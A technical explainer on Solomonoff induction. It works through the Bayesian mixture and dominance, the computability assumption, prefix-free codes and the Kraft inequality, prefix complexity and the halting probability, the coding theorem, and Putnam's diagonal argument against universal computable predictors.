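# The universal prior and the assumption that the environment is computable

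## Predicting with a weighted mixture of hypotheses

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Symbols arrive one at a time from an unknown source, and at each step the predictor gives a probability for the next one. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more starting weight, and predicts with the weighted average. Hypotheses that fit the data badly lose weight, and the others gain it. The same predictor applies to every problem, and its probabilities provably approach the true ones, provided that a program could in principle calculate the true ones. Much of the case for the theory depends on this condition and on what happens when it fails.

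Ray Solomonoff first set out the idea in a 1960 technical report. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he based the probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it, but admitted that he offered few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied much of the rigour around 1970. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount that Levin struggled with Solomonoff's informal style, and that Solomonoff welcomed Levin's cleaner framework except for one feature, which the two debated at length on technical grounds. In 2000, Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined Solomonoff's mixture with decision theory to define an agent, now known as AIXI, that chooses actions as well as making forecasts.

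### The prediction task

We can treat the symbols as bits, since text, pictures and share prices can all be encoded in 0s and 1s. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the task as repeated one-step prediction. In each round, the predictor looks at the bits so far, states a probability for 0 and a probability for 1, and then sees the next bit. Its predictions don't affect which bits come next.

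The environment, written μ, is whatever generates the bits. The theory uses only the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x, for each finite string x, and requires no details of how the environment produces the bits. If the bits record flips of a fair coin, with 1 for heads, every string of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so μ(0110) = 1/16.

The empty string has probability one, because every sequence begins with it, and the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions add up to the probability of the string itself: μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). A rule that assigns numbers to strings in this way is a measure. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is μ(x1)/μ(x).

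A deterministic environment can also be described as a probability distribution. The one that always produces 010101… gives probability one to every beginning of that sequence and zero to every other string. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) notes that "environment", "model" and "hypothesis" all mean essentially the same thing in this theory, a probability distribution over observations. Usually, ν denotes a candidate and μ denotes the true environment.

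### Three coins

Suppose somebody is tossing one of three coins: a fair one, a biased one that lands heads three times in four, and one with two heads. These three make up the hypothesis class, the set of candidate environments. Each starts with a prior weight w, a positive number that expresses how much belief it gets before any toss. Let the weights be 1/2 for the fair coin and 1/4 for each of the others. The mixture, written ξ, is the weighted average of the candidates:

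ξ(x) = the sum, over all ν in the class, of w(ν) × ν(x)

The mixture gives heads on the first toss a probability of ξ(1) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1 = 11/16, or about 0.69.

Now heads comes up. Bayes' rule multiplies each coin's weight by its probability of heads, then divides by 11/16 so that the weights again sum to one. The fair coin's weight goes from 1/2 to (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ 11/16 = 4/11, the biased coin's from 1/4 to 3/11, and the two-headed coin's from 1/4 to 4/11. These new weights, called posterior weights, change as follows after two more heads and then a tail.

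| Tosses so far | Fair coin | Biased coin | Two-headed coin | Forecast for heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| 111 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 1110 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.61 |

The tail permanently rules out the two-headed coin, because its weight is now zero and multiplying zero by anything gives zero. The fair coin, which had a low weight after three heads, now has the highest weight.

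There are two equivalent ways to calculate the last column, and neither requires deciding which coin is being flipped. The first is to average the coins' forecasts using the current weights. After a single head, that gives 4/11 × 1/2 + 3/11 × 3/4 + 4/11 × 1 = 3/4. The second is to divide ξ(11) = 33/64 by ξ(1) = 11/16, which also gives 3/4.

The mixture has one property that nearly everything later depends on. Working through the sum for the four tosses gives ξ(1110) = 59/1024. The fair coin's term alone accounts for 1/2 × 1/16 = 32/1024 of that. A sum of terms that are never negative can't be smaller than any one of them, so for every string x and every ν in the class:

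ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) × ν(x)

This inequality is called dominance. It is easy to prove, and Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls it the mixture's most important property. It matters because w(ν) stays the same however long the string grows. After a million tosses of the fair coin, the mixture still gives the observed string at least half the probability that the fair coin gives it. If a predictor's forecasts stayed much worse than the fair coin's, this ratio would typically shrink with each toss and soon fall below one half. The error bounds for Solomonoff induction come from dominance.

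### What a program can calculate

Solomonoff extended the mixture from three coins to every hypothesis a computer can express. This requires a definition of a computer, and the standard one is the Turing machine, an idealised device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape of unlimited length. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other, given a description of it. Zvonkin and Levin, in *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, describe as generally accepted the hypothesis that Turing machines can carry out everything people would intuitively call an algorithm. The hypothesis goes back to the logician Alonzo Church.

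Some programs run forever without giving an answer, and no general method can tell in advance which ones will. Computability therefore comes in degrees. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, place the theory's quantities on a scale of these degrees, three of which matter most.

A number is computable if a program can return it to any requested accuracy and then stop. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 1/π, the probability of three heads in a row is 1/π³, which is computable because a program can calculate it to any number of digits.

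A number is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below through estimates that never decrease, with no way to tell how close they are. The standard example is the universal prior M, where M(x) is the probability that a universal monotone machine writes output starting with x when its input bits are coin flips. A monotone machine reads its input and writes its output bit by bit and never erases. Leike and Hutter describe approximating M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2⁻ⁿ to a total each time a program of length n finishes writing x. The total never falls, but a program that has written nothing for a billion steps may still write x on the next one, so we can never be sure that the total is close to M(x).

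The weakest of the three levels is limit-computability, where a program's estimates eventually settle on the right value but may rise and fall before then. The forecast M(x1)/M(x) is limit-computable. The estimates of its numerator and denominator both rise over time, so the ratio can fall from 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 when the denominator grows, then rise to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 when the numerator grows. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which anyone can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close if the program has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

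A computable measure is a measure whose values a program can calculate to any requested accuracy. The outcomes themselves need not be predictable. The fair coin's measure is computable because a program only has to count the n bits in x and return 2⁻ⁿ. With probability one, however, the coin produces an infinite sequence that no program can print. Every program is a finite string, so all programs can be put in a numbered list, and so can the infinite sequences they print. Each particular infinite sequence has a probability below 2⁻ⁿ for every n, so its probability is zero. The probabilities of all the sequences on the list therefore add up to zero.

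Gács and Vitányi give a mixed case, a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. This too comes from a computable measure. The forecasts of Solomonoff's predictor approach 1/2 at the odd places and certainty about the correct digit at the even ones. A coin's tosses would not come from a computable measure if its chance of heads were a number that no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy, although nobody watching the tosses would notice anything unusual.

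### The assumption about the world

The convergence proof assumes that the true environment μ belongs to the hypothesis class and has positive prior weight, w(μ) > 0. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that the Bayesian method needs a class that contains the correct hypothesis. Under this assumption, dominance applies to the true environment, so ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) × μ(x). Without it, the proof cannot use this inequality for the environment that produces the data.

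The mixture can predict badly if the true coin is not one of its three hypotheses. Suppose the person tossing uses a fourth coin that lands heads one time in ten. The two-headed coin loses all its weight at the first tail. As the tosses continue, the biased coin's weight shrinks toward zero and the fair coin's weight approaches one. The mixture's forecast for heads therefore approaches 1/2, even though the true probability is 1/10.

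A hypothesis needs positive weight as well as membership in the class, and a prior that looks harmless can fail to provide it. In Hutter's example, the unknown is the fraction of ravens that are black. If we spread belief evenly over all fractions from 0 to 1, as Bayes and Laplace did, every exact fraction has weight zero, including the fraction 1, "all ravens are black". If the first n ravens are all black, this prior gives probability (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) that the next k will be too. With a thousand seen and a thousand to come, that is about one half. The probability falls to zero as k grows, so no number of black ravens can confirm that all ravens are black.

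Solomonoff's class deals with both problems by being very large. It includes the fourth coin and a world of only black ravens. Programs can be numbered, so there are only countably many computable measures, and each can have a positive weight. The assumption is then just that μ is computable. Levin later widened the class slightly to include rules that are only lower semicomputable, so that a machine can list the hypotheses. AIXI has the same starting point. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives AIXI's intended range as any computable environment, deterministic or stochastic.

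Hutter argues that assuming the truth lies within a class of hypotheses becomes less restrictive as the class grows, and that the class of computable measures is pretty large for practical purposes. Sterkenburg replies that the assumption is still a restriction, and one that is hard to evaluate. He cites a remark by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature, so far as Schervish knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Gács and Vitányi also concede that it is fair to criticize the theory for assuming that the sources are computable when the formula that predicts them is not.

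The convergence result holds however the environment's program was chosen, so the prior need not describe how worlds come into being. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from the picture of a world that comes from a randomly chosen program, but it notes that the forecasts would still become right in the long run if an adversary picked the program to make prediction as hard as possible. The proof requires only that w(μ) be above zero, and the size of w(μ) affects only how long the learning may take.

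### Two sums that are at most one

The prior weights of all the hypotheses sum to at most one. Under any single hypothesis, the probabilities of the possible next symbols also sum to at most one. These are separate conditions, though readers often confuse them.

The condition on next symbols exists because a program may stop writing. A program that writes a single 1 and then nothing more gives ν(1) = 1 but ν(10) = ν(11) = 0, so the two extensions together have less probability than the string they extend. A rule that permits such losses, with ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) in place of equality, is a semimeasure. (Leike and Hutter also let the empty string have a probability below one.) Mixing this program with the fair coin, at weight 1/2 each, gives ξ(1) = 3/4 and ξ(10) = ξ(11) = 1/8. After a 1 has arrived, the forecast is therefore 1/6 for 0 and 1/6 for 1. Two thirds of the probability for the next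 bit is assigned to neither value, even though the prior weights sum to one.

Prior weights that sum to less than one have no such effect. If the three coins' weights are halved to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, ξ halves for every string. A forecast is a ratio of two values of ξ, so the factor of one half cancels and the last column of the table stays the same. Rathmanner and Hutter require the weights to sum to exactly one, while Hutter's earlier paper allows any sum up to one, but the difference doesn't affect prediction. The theory does have to rule out a sum above one, which takes some care when there are infinitely many programs. For example, giving every binary string of length n a weight of 2⁻ⁿ fails because there are 2ⁿ such strings, so the weights for each length add up to one and the total is infinite. Gács and Vitányi report that Solomonoff ran into this problem in 1960 and fixed it ad hoc.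 The cleaner solution is to restrict which strings count as programs, so that the Kraft inequality keeps the sum from exceeding one.

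## Prefix-free programs and why the prior weights sum to at most one

A program of n bits has a natural weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the probability that n fair coin flips produce it. But the weights of all binary strings add up to infinity, because the strings of each length contribute a total of 1.

On an ordinary universal machine, the working programs have infinite total weight, even though most binary strings are not working programs. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, shows that this is true even of the programs for a single output x. Some machine prints x on every input. The universal machine simulates it after reading a fixed instruction of c bits, and any string may follow that instruction. For each length, the programs formed by adding a string of that length to the instruction have a total weight of 2⁻ᶜ, and there are infinitely many lengths, so the sum is infinite.

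The total is infinite because the sum counts the same coin-flip sequences many times. Half of all sequences begin with 0, so the program 0 gets weight 1/2. A quarter of all sequences begin with 01, and the program 01 gets another 1/4 for them, even though the weight of 0 already includes them. If no program is the beginning of another, no sequence is counted twice.

### The Kraft inequality

A set of strings is prefix-free if none of them is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set. If they stand for the letters A, B, C and D, the stream 0111010110 splits into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110, which decodes to ADABC. The receiver can recognise each codeword as soon as its last bit arrives, so the stream needs no separators.

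By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2 to the power of minus the length over all codewords in a prefix-free set is at most one. To prove this, we assign each codeword its own part of the interval from 0 to 1. The codeword 10, for example, gets the numbers whose binary digits start with 0.10. These run from 1/2 up to 3/4, an interval of length 1/4, or 2⁻². Similarly, every codeword of n bits gets an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ.

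If neither of two codewords is the beginning of the other, they must differ at some digit. Before the first difference their digits are the same, so both codewords lie in the same interval. At the first difference, one goes into the lower half of that interval and the other into the upper half, so their own intervals don't overlap. Non-overlapping intervals between 0 and 1 have a total length of at most 1, even if there are infinitely many of them.

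The intervals for 0, 10, 110 and 111 run from 0 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 3/4, from 3/4 to 7/8 and from 7/8 to 1. They fill the whole space, so their lengths sum to exactly 1 and no fifth codeword can be added. The infinite set 10, 110, 1110, 11110 and so on is also prefix-free, but its interval lengths sum to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. None of these codewords begins with 0, so the interval from 0 to 1/2 is still free.

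The inequality depends only on the lengths, so it can hold for a code that isn't prefix-free. Bédard's example is 0, 01, 011 and 111. These codewords have the same four lengths as before, but 0 is the beginning of 01. Every stream of them still has only one reading, though the receiver may have to look ahead to find it. Brockway McMillan proved that every code whose streams have only one reading satisfies the Kraft inequality too. Replacing the prefix-free condition with this weaker one would therefore not permit shorter codewords.

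### What it costs to mark the end of a program

An ordinary Turing machine can detect where its program ends because a blank follows the last bit. Bédard points out that this blank is in effect a third symbol, left out of the program's length. A self-delimiting program has no such blank, so its bits must indicate where it ends.

Writing every bit twice and adding 01 at the end makes any program self-delimiting. For example, the string 0110 becomes 00 11 11 00 01. A machine that reads two bits at a time can detect the end of the program by the first pair of unequal bits. This encoding uses 2n + 2 bits for a program of n bits, which is wasteful for long programs.

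The encoding is shorter if only the digits stating the program's length are doubled. The number 1,000 has ten binary digits, so a header with each digit doubled, followed by 01, takes 22 bits. The 1,000 bits of the program can then follow unchanged, since the machine has already read the length. The header can be shortened in the same way, by first stating in doubled digits that the length has ten digits, then giving those ten digits undoubled, followed by the program.

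| Method | Extra bits for a program of 1,000 bits | Extra bits for a program of 1,000,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Double every bit | 1,002 | 1,000,002 |
| Double the length header | 22 | 42 |
| Header for the header | 20 | 32 |

A length header adds about 2 log₂ n bits to a program of n bits. Giving the header its own length header reduces the total overhead to about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) gives both bounds. The step can be repeated, but it saves less each time.

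The Kraft inequality also limits how short a header can be. Suppose the header adds h(n) bits to every string of length n. Each of the 2ⁿ strings of that length contributes 2 to the power of −(n + h(n)) to the sum, so together they contribute 2 to the power of −h(n). If h(n) = log₂ n, this is 1/n, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so no method can use only log₂ n extra bits at every length. If h(n) = 2 log₂ n, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, and adding one more bit to each program halves it to 0.82, which is below the limit of 1.

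### From lengths back to codewords

The converse of the Kraft inequality is also true, so for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix-free code with exactly those lengths. If the whole list is known in advance, we can assign intervals from left to right, starting with the shortest codewords. For example, the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3 give the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111.

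The lengths often arrive one at a time, and each needs a codeword before the next is known. A careless choice can then waste space. If two requests for 2-bit codewords get 01 and 10, half of the interval is still free, but in two separate quarters, so a request for a 1-bit codeword fails. Gregory Chaitin showed in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975) that always taking the leftmost free interval of the right size never fails. If the lengths 3, 1, 3 and 2 arrive in that order, this rule works as follows.

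| Length requested | Codeword | Intervals still free |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 000 | 1/8 to 1/4, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/2 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/8 to 1/4, 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 3 | 001 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 2 | 01 | none |

Chaitin credits the proof to N. J. Pippenger. It relies on the pattern in the last column, where the free intervals all have different lengths and get longer from left to right. Suppose the pattern holds when a request for n bits arrives. The rule uses the first free interval that is at least 2⁻ⁿ long. If that interval is longer than 2⁻ⁿ, the rule gives the codeword the leftmost 2⁻ⁿ and splits the rest into pieces of length 2⁻ⁿ, twice 2⁻ⁿ, and so on up to half the old interval. The pattern still holds afterward, because the free intervals further left were too short for the request and are therefore shorter than the new pieces, while those further right are longer.

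The rule could fail only if every free interval were shorter than 2⁻ⁿ. Since the free lengths are different powers of two, they would be at most 1/2 × 2⁻ⁿ, 1/4 × 2⁻ⁿ and so on, and because there are finitely many, the total free length would be less than 2⁻ⁿ. Adding the request would then make the list sum to more than one.

*Complexity and Avoidance* (2022) states the Kraft–Chaitin theorem in terms of machines. If a program lists pairs of an output and a length, and the lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality, then some machine with prefix-free programs produces each output from a program of the length paired with it.

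### Prefix complexity and the halting probability

Chaitin suggests thinking of a computer as the decoder at the receiving end of a channel, with programs as the codewords. His machine has a program tape that holds only 0s and 1s, and its reading head can only move to the right. A computation succeeds if the machine halts with the head on the last bit of the program. If the machine halts after reading a program p, it never reads the extra bits of a longer program that starts with p, so the longer program does not succeed. The successful programs are therefore prefix-free.

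One such machine can simulate all the others. It counts the 0s before the first 1 on its tape, and if there are i of them, it runs the rest of the tape as a program for machine number i. The prefix complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this universal machine print x and halt.

K depends on the choice of universal machine, but only up to a constant. Any program for machine number i also runs on Chaitin's universal machine if we put i + 1 extra bits in front of it, whatever the program prints. Two universal machines can simulate each other in this way, so their values of K differ by at most a fixed number of bits. That number can be large. If it is 20, switching machines can change a weight of 2^−K by a factor of about a million.

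The hypotheses form a numbered list, ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, and the prior gives νᵢ the weight 2^(−K(i)). The program whose length is K(i) only has to print i and halt, even if νᵢ describes an endless sequence.

These weights sum to at most one. Each index has a shortest program, and two indices can't share one, because a program prints only one thing. All these programs belong to the prefix-free set of programs that halt. Their weights therefore sum to no more than the weights of all halting programs together, which is the number that Chaitin introduced as the halting probability, now usually written Ω:

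sum over all i of 2^(−K(i)) ≤ Ω = sum over all halting programs p of 2^(−length of p) ≤ 1

If a coin flip determines each bit the universal machine reads, Ω is the probability that the machine halts. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* says that the bound should be obvious once we recognise the sum as a probability.

Ω is strictly below one because some machine on the list, say number j, never halts on any program. No halting program can therefore start with j zeros and a 1, so an interval of length 2^(−(j+1)) is empty. The sum of the weights is smaller still, because each index i has many programs and its weight 2^(−K(i)) includes only the shortest.

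No program can calculate Ω to arbitrary accuracy. Like M(x), it is only lower semicomputable, meaning that a running total of the weights of halted programs approaches it from below. Suppose we knew that Ω begins 0.101 in binary, so it lies between 5/8 and 6/8. Once the running total reached 5/8, less than 1/8 would be missing. Any program of three bits or fewer that halted later would add at least 1/8, so those still running would never halt. In the same way, the first n bits of Ω would determine which programs of up to n bits halt. A program that could calculate Ω would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Forecasts made with the prior don't depend on the exact value of Ω, because a common factor in the weights cancels out.

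### Several programs for one hypothesis

The same hypothesis can appear many times in the list. One program for the fair coin might calculate its probabilities directly, while another does some pointless arithmetic first. No general method can determine whether two programs define the same probabilities, so we can't remove all the duplicates.

An environment can appear in the mixture under several indices without causing a problem. Suppose the fair coin has index 3 with weight 1/8 and index 8 with weight 1/32. The mixture is the same as if the fair coin appeared once with weight 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32. The sum of all the weights is also the same, and dominance holds with the larger weight, 5/32. Alternatively, we can count each environment only once. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) does this by defining K(ν) as the smallest K(i) among the indices of ν. This drops the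 other terms, so it can only reduce the sum.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* deliberately adds up the duplicates. Its weight for a hypothesis is the probability that coin flips spell out any description of it. Each description has a length header, and coin flips spell out some description with probability one, so the weights sum to exactly one. A hypothesis can get a high weight by having a huge number of long descriptions, even if it has no short one. A drawback is that switching to a different universal machine can change these weights by more than any fixed factor, which can't happen with 2^(−K(i)).

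In a discussion below the same post, its writer shows that different weights can produce the same mixture. If a third hypothesis is an equal blend of the first two, weights of 1/3 on all three produce the same mixture as weights of 1/2 on the first two alone, because the blend's 1/3 divides equally between them. The forecasts are identical, although the two priors give each hypothesis a different probability.

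### Whether the prior needs prefix-free programs

The prior would still work without prefix-free programs. Hutter requires only that the weights be positive and sum to at most one, and many simple choices satisfy this. For example, the hypothesis with index i can have the weight 1/(i(i+1)), which makes the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Each weight equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), so the intermediate terms cancel and the first n weights sum to 1 − 1/(n+1). The full sum is exactly one. Dominance holds for these weights, as it does for any others that meet the requirement.

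Even the original weights on all binary strings are easy to fix. If we divide the weight of each string of length n by n(n+1), the strings of that length together contribute 1/(n(n+1)) instead of 1, and the total over all lengths n ≥ 1 is one.

Any such prior still corresponds to a prefix-free code, even if it was defined without mentioning one. To get the codeword lengths, we take minus the base-2 logarithm of each weight and round it up to a whole number. Weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20 give lengths of 1, 3, 4 and 5. Rounding up can only lower the Kraft sum, so the sum is still at most one, and by the converse of Kraft's inequality there is a prefix-free code with these lengths. Each original weight is within a factor of two of the weight its codeword would get.

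The choice of code affects how much weight particular hypotheses get. A predictor's log-loss on a string, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave that string. By dominance, the mixture's log-loss exceeds that of a hypothesis ν by at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits, however long the string grows. Under the prior 1/(i(i+1)), the hypothesis with index 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has weight about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so the bound is about 2,000 bits. But this index has a very short description. A program can encode the number 1,000 in 22 bits and the instruction to raise 2 to that power in a fixed number c of further bits. The weight 2^(−K(i)) is therefore at least 2^(−(22+c)), and the bound is at most 22 + c bits.

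Few indices are as simple as 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Hutter notes that 2^(−K(i)) is at most 1/i for most i, and that up to a constant factor it is never below 1/(i (log₂ i)²). Most hypotheses therefore get a weight of roughly one over their index, which the statisticians Harold Jeffreys and Jorma Rissanen had recommended for other reasons. A hypothesis gets more weight if its index has a pattern that lets a short program compute it.

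### The coding theorem

Because the programs are prefix-free, the prior can be interpreted as a coin-flipping experiment. If the universal machine reads fair coin flips as input until it halts, P(i) is the probability that it prints i. This probability is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that print i, so it is at least 2^(−K(i)), the contribution of the shortest such program. The sum of P(i) over all outputs is exactly Ω, the probability that the machine halts.

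P(i) could in principle be far larger than 2^(−K(i)). Bédard gives the example of a string with three programs of the minimum length K and four that are one bit longer. Together they contribute 3 + 4/2 = 5 times 2^(−K). For longer outputs the number of short programs might grow without limit, and the factor with it. The coding theorem says that this never happens. There is one constant factor C, the same for every i, such that:

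2^(−K(i)) ≤ P(i) ≤ C × 2^(−K(i))

So an output that coin flips produce with high probability must have a short program. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits the theorem to Levin (1974), and Chaitin's paper also proves it.

The proof uses the Kraft–Chaitin theorem. An algorithm runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the weight found so far for each output. Whenever a total reaches a new power of two, 2⁻ᵏ, the algorithm requests a codeword of k + 1 bits for that output. In Bédard's example, a 5-bit program prints the string 11011, which brings its total to 1/32, so the string gets a 6-bit codeword. A 6-bit program for the same string raises the total to 3/64, which is still below 1/16, so no new codeword is requested. A 3-bit program then raises the total to 11/64, which is above 1/8, so the string gets a 4-bit codeword.

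These requests always fit in the available space. If the highest power of two that an output's total ever reaches is 2⁻ᵏ, its codewords use at most 1/2 × 2⁻ᵏ + 1/4 × 2⁻ᵏ + …, which is at most 2⁻ᵏ and therefore at most P(i). The requests for all outputs together therefore sum to at most one, so by the Kraft–Chaitin theorem some machine decodes them. The last codeword for i is less than two bits longer than −log₂ P(i). The universal machine can imitate this decoder using a fixed number of extra bits, so K(i) exceeds −log₂ P(i) by at most a constant.

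The argument uses only the facts that P is lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approximate it from below, and that it sums to at most one, so it applies to any weights w(i) with these properties, including 1/(i(i+1)). For each such w, 2^(−K(i)) is at least w(i) divided by a constant that does not depend on i. A program can also approximate 2^(−K(i)) from below by searching for ever shorter programs for i, so the weights 2^(−K(i)) are the largest lower semicomputable weights, up to a constant factor. Hutter puts the base-2 logarithm of the constant for w at about the length of the shortest program for w.

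A prior that no computable prior exceeds by more than a constant factor must itself be incomputable. Suppose a program calculates weights w(i) that sum to at most one. These weights must shrink towards zero, so another program can search for an index with weight below 1/4, then a later one with weight below 1/16, then one below 1/64, and so on. If it gives these indices the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the new weights exceed the old ones by factors of more than 2, 4, 8 and so on, without limit.

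For prediction, the advantage of 2^(−K(i)) is smaller than the example of index 2¹⁰⁰⁰ suggests. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that all lower semicomputable priors produce the same mixture up to a constant factor if they give positive weight to every hypothesis in Levin's widened class. The mixture with weights 2^(−K(i)) is itself in that class, at some index j. A predictor with the prior 1/(i(i+1)) therefore gives this mixture the weight 1/(j(j+1)), and its log-loss exceeds the mixture's by at most log₂(j(j+1)) bits. On data from hypothesis number 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the predictor's log-loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 22 + c + log₂(j(j+1)) bits, which may be far below the 2,000-bit bound from its own weight for the hypothesis.

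## Which hypotheses can be listed by a machine

The weight 2^(−K(i)) belongs to a number i, and it becomes the weight of a hypothesis only through a numbered list of hypotheses. To approximate the mixture, a program must be able to take any i and start calculating the probabilities that hypothesis i assigns. The natural list would contain exactly the computable measures. No program can produce that list or calculate a mixture over all computable measures. Both facts follow from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

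### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticizing the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam set two conditions for such a formula. It should eventually pick up any computable pattern, such as a sequence with 1s at exactly the prime-numbered positions, and it should itself be computable. Putnam proved that no formula can meet both conditions.

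The proof takes any computable predictor and builds a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Before writing each bit, a program calculates the probability the predictor gives to a 1, given the bits so far. If this probability is above 1/2, the program writes 0, and otherwise it writes 1. The predictor therefore gives each actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, but to learn the sequence it would have to give the correct bits probabilities that approach 1. The sequence is computable because this program generates it.

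Suppose the predictor is Laplace's rule, which assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1 after seeing k 1s in n bits.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The program writes 101010…, a pattern most people would recognise after a few bits. Laplace's rule only counts the 1s, so it never learns the pattern. It gives the first six bits a probability of 1/140, the product of the last column, while a fair coin gives them 1/64. We could repair the rule by mixing in the hypothesis that the bits alternate. The repaired predictor would learn 101010…, but it is also computable, so the same construction produces a different sequence that it doesn't learn.

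A program can calculate a computable measure's values to any accuracy, but it may never be able to determine whether a probability is exactly 1/2 or slightly more. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) avoids this problem by using approximations. If the program calculates each probability to within 0.1 and always picks the bit with the lower approximate value, the predictor gives each chosen bit a probability of at most 0.6. Its probability for the first n bits is then at most 0.6ⁿ, which still shrinks to zero as n grows. The argument also covers predictors whose probabilities for the two possible next bits sum to less than one, because the two still can't both be above 1/2.

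The same construction shows that no computable measure dominates all computable measures. The deterministic environment that produces the sequence is a computable measure that gives every beginning of the sequence probability one. To dominate it with constant w, the predictor would have to give every beginning a probability of at least w. But the predictor gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, which eventually falls below any positive w. For w = 1/1000, this happens by the tenth bit.

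### Why no program lists the computable measures

A mixture that gives every computable measure a positive weight dominates all of them, so it can't be computable. Solomonoff proposed this mixture in a 1964 paper as one of several models, and Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff already noted that it can't be computed.

Any program that lists computable measures must leave some out. Suppose a program could list them all, so that it returned νᵢ(x) to any accuracy when given i and x, and let νᵢ have weight 2⁻ⁱ in the mixture ξ. To find ξ(x) to within 1/1000, we could calculate the first eleven terms closely and ignore the rest, whose weights sum to 1/2048. The same method would work for any accuracy, so ξ would be computable, which contradicts Putnam's argument. For any list a program does produce, Putnam's construction gives a missing measure, the environment that always does the opposite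 of what the mixture over the list predicts.

A machine can easily list programs, but picking out the ones that define measures is difficult. A program might return sensible probabilities for every string of up to a million bits and then run forever on a longer one, and no general method can detect this in advance.

Functions on whole numbers have the same problem, and Sterkenburg uses its well-known solution to explain Levin's. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that return an answer for every number, as f₁, f₂, .... The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and return an answer for every number. But g differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on, so it isn't on the list. The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that sometimes give no answer. If g is then f₇, for example, its definition requires g(7) = g(7) + 1, which only means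 that the program for g never finishes on input 7.

### Levin's larger class

Levin similarly changed the hypotheses from computable measures to lower semicomputable semimeasures. A program then needs only to approximate a hypothesis's probabilities from below, and the probabilities of a string's one-symbol extensions may add up to less than the probability of the string itself.

Both changes are needed. If hypotheses could lose probability but still had to be computable, Putnam's argument would apply as before. If they only had to be approximable from below but couldn't lose probability, the class wouldn't grow at all, as *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) shows. Under a measure, the probabilities of the four two-bit strings sum to one. Once a program has found lower bounds for 00, 01 and 10 that add up to 0.7, the probability of 11 can be at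 most 0.3. Rising lower bounds for some strings therefore give falling upper bounds for the others. The program can stop when the two bounds for a string are close enough, so the measure is computable.

A program can list the larger class by listing all monotone machines, since each has a finite table of rules. When a monotone machine reads coin flips, its output starts with x with some probability, and these probabilities form a lower semicomputable semimeasure. The program doesn't have to check whether a machine ever gets stuck, because a machine that does is still a legitimate hypothesis. It loses the probability of the inputs on which it gets stuck.

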